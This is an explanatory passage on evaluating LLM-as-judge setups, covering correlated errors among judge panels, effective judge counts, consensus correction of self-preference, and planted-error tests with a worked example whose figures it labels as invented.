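Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between judges' errors on pairs of answers with a known better one. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. They converted the correlation into a number of independent judges:

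effective judges = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average error correlation)

The average correlation between judges was 0.206, so averaging all ten reduced random error about as much as averaging 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges would. This figure doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right.

Three of their panels judged the same 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench:

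| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading commercial models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strong models come from different companies but share many of their errors, so a second or third one adds little. A single strong model is still far more accurate than all five small models together. Someone who grades with a small local model would gain more from one strong model than from four more small ones, provided they can send their tables to another company.

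Choosing a judge from another family is still sensible, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or architecture, and between more accurate models. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the error correlation was 0.42 between commercial models from different companies, 0.40 among Google's models, and only 0.07 between a commercial model and a small open one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that language models also shared errors with a different kind of judge.

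Researchers can also use a panel's consensus to correct each judge's ratings. Zhang and colleagues' correction raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. It also narrowed the range of self-preference. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did, and afterwards between 15% lower and 4% higher. Much of the improvement came from weak judges, and the correction may make a very good judge slightly worse.

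### Planting errors to test a judge

A practitioner can use a planted-error test to learn part of how well a particular model grades its own descriptions of particular tables, which none of these results can show. Hu and colleagues ran such a test by editing WebNLG texts. Doddapaneni and colleagues ran another, in which the judges missed more than half of the errors on average. Llama 3 70B did especially badly there. Without a reference, its score stayed the same for 95% of the planted factual errors but for only 75% of the harmless edits. It had no source to check the answers against, so it should do better with a table.

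The test starts with 100 texts by the model that a person has checked and found sound. The tester makes five edited copies of each, and the model grades every version in a fresh prompt. The tester then counts how often an edited copy gets a lower matching score than its original.

Newer tests suggest some precautions. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) put its numeric errors in the middle of each solution, so that a judge couldn't find them by checking only the first or last step. It also compared judges only on solutions that they had marked in every version. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) varies the position and surroundings of each change, which suggests not putting every error in the same place. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a tool for testing judges, includes harmless edits such as paraphrases and extra blank lines.

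Suppose one of the texts is "Michael Dahlquist, a drummer, was born in Seattle in 1965. He died in Skokie in 2005." The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the method.

| Edit | Example | Score that should fall | Falls in 100 of the model's own texts | Falls in 100 texts by another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "born in Skokie" | Consistency | 71 | 74 |
| Unsupported sentence | "He toured Europe twice." | Consistency | 22 | 25 |
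| Omission | "a drummer" removed | Relevance | 9 | 11 |
| Disfluency | "He die in Skokie at 2005." | Fluency | 80 | 78 |
| Harmless rewording | "Born in Seattle in 1965, …" | None | 6 | 7 |

(Assume that the harmless rewording lowers each of the three scores equally often.)

This judge detects wrong values and bad grammar but misses most padding. Its relevance score falls about as often for an omission as for a harmless rewording, so it is useless for finding omissions. With 100 texts, the margin of error on the 71 is about 9 points either way. The difference between 71 and 74 is therefore too small to interpret, but 71 against 90 would suggest that the judge grades its own text more leniently. With weighted marks, almost any edit changes the score slightly, so only falls larger than those from harmless rewordings should count.

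However, the planted errors aren't the model's own. The model may easily spot "born in Skokie" when grading and still repeat the misreadings it made when writing. So people also need to check a sample of unedited texts. Suppose they check 100 and find errors in 30, and the model gave less than full marks for consistency to 9 of those 30 and to 7 of the 70 sound texts. The model then catches 30% of the texts with real errors, a much lower rate than for planted wrong values, and wrongly marks down 10% of the sound ones.

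These two rates show how much of an improvement the scores will reveal:

visible difference = real difference × (share of faulty texts marked down − share of sound texts marked down)

If a judge marks down 30% of faulty texts and 10% of sound ones, and a new prompt cuts the share of faulty texts from 30% to 10%, the judge will mark down 16% of the old texts and 12% of the new ones. The real difference of 20 points shows up as only 4. An 80% chance of detecting that 4-point difference would take about 1,200 texts per prompt, compared with about 60 for a perfect judge, which would show the full 20 points.

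The human-checked sample remains useful after any change to the judge. A claim-by-claim prompt is worth the extra calls if it raises the 30% without raising the 10%.
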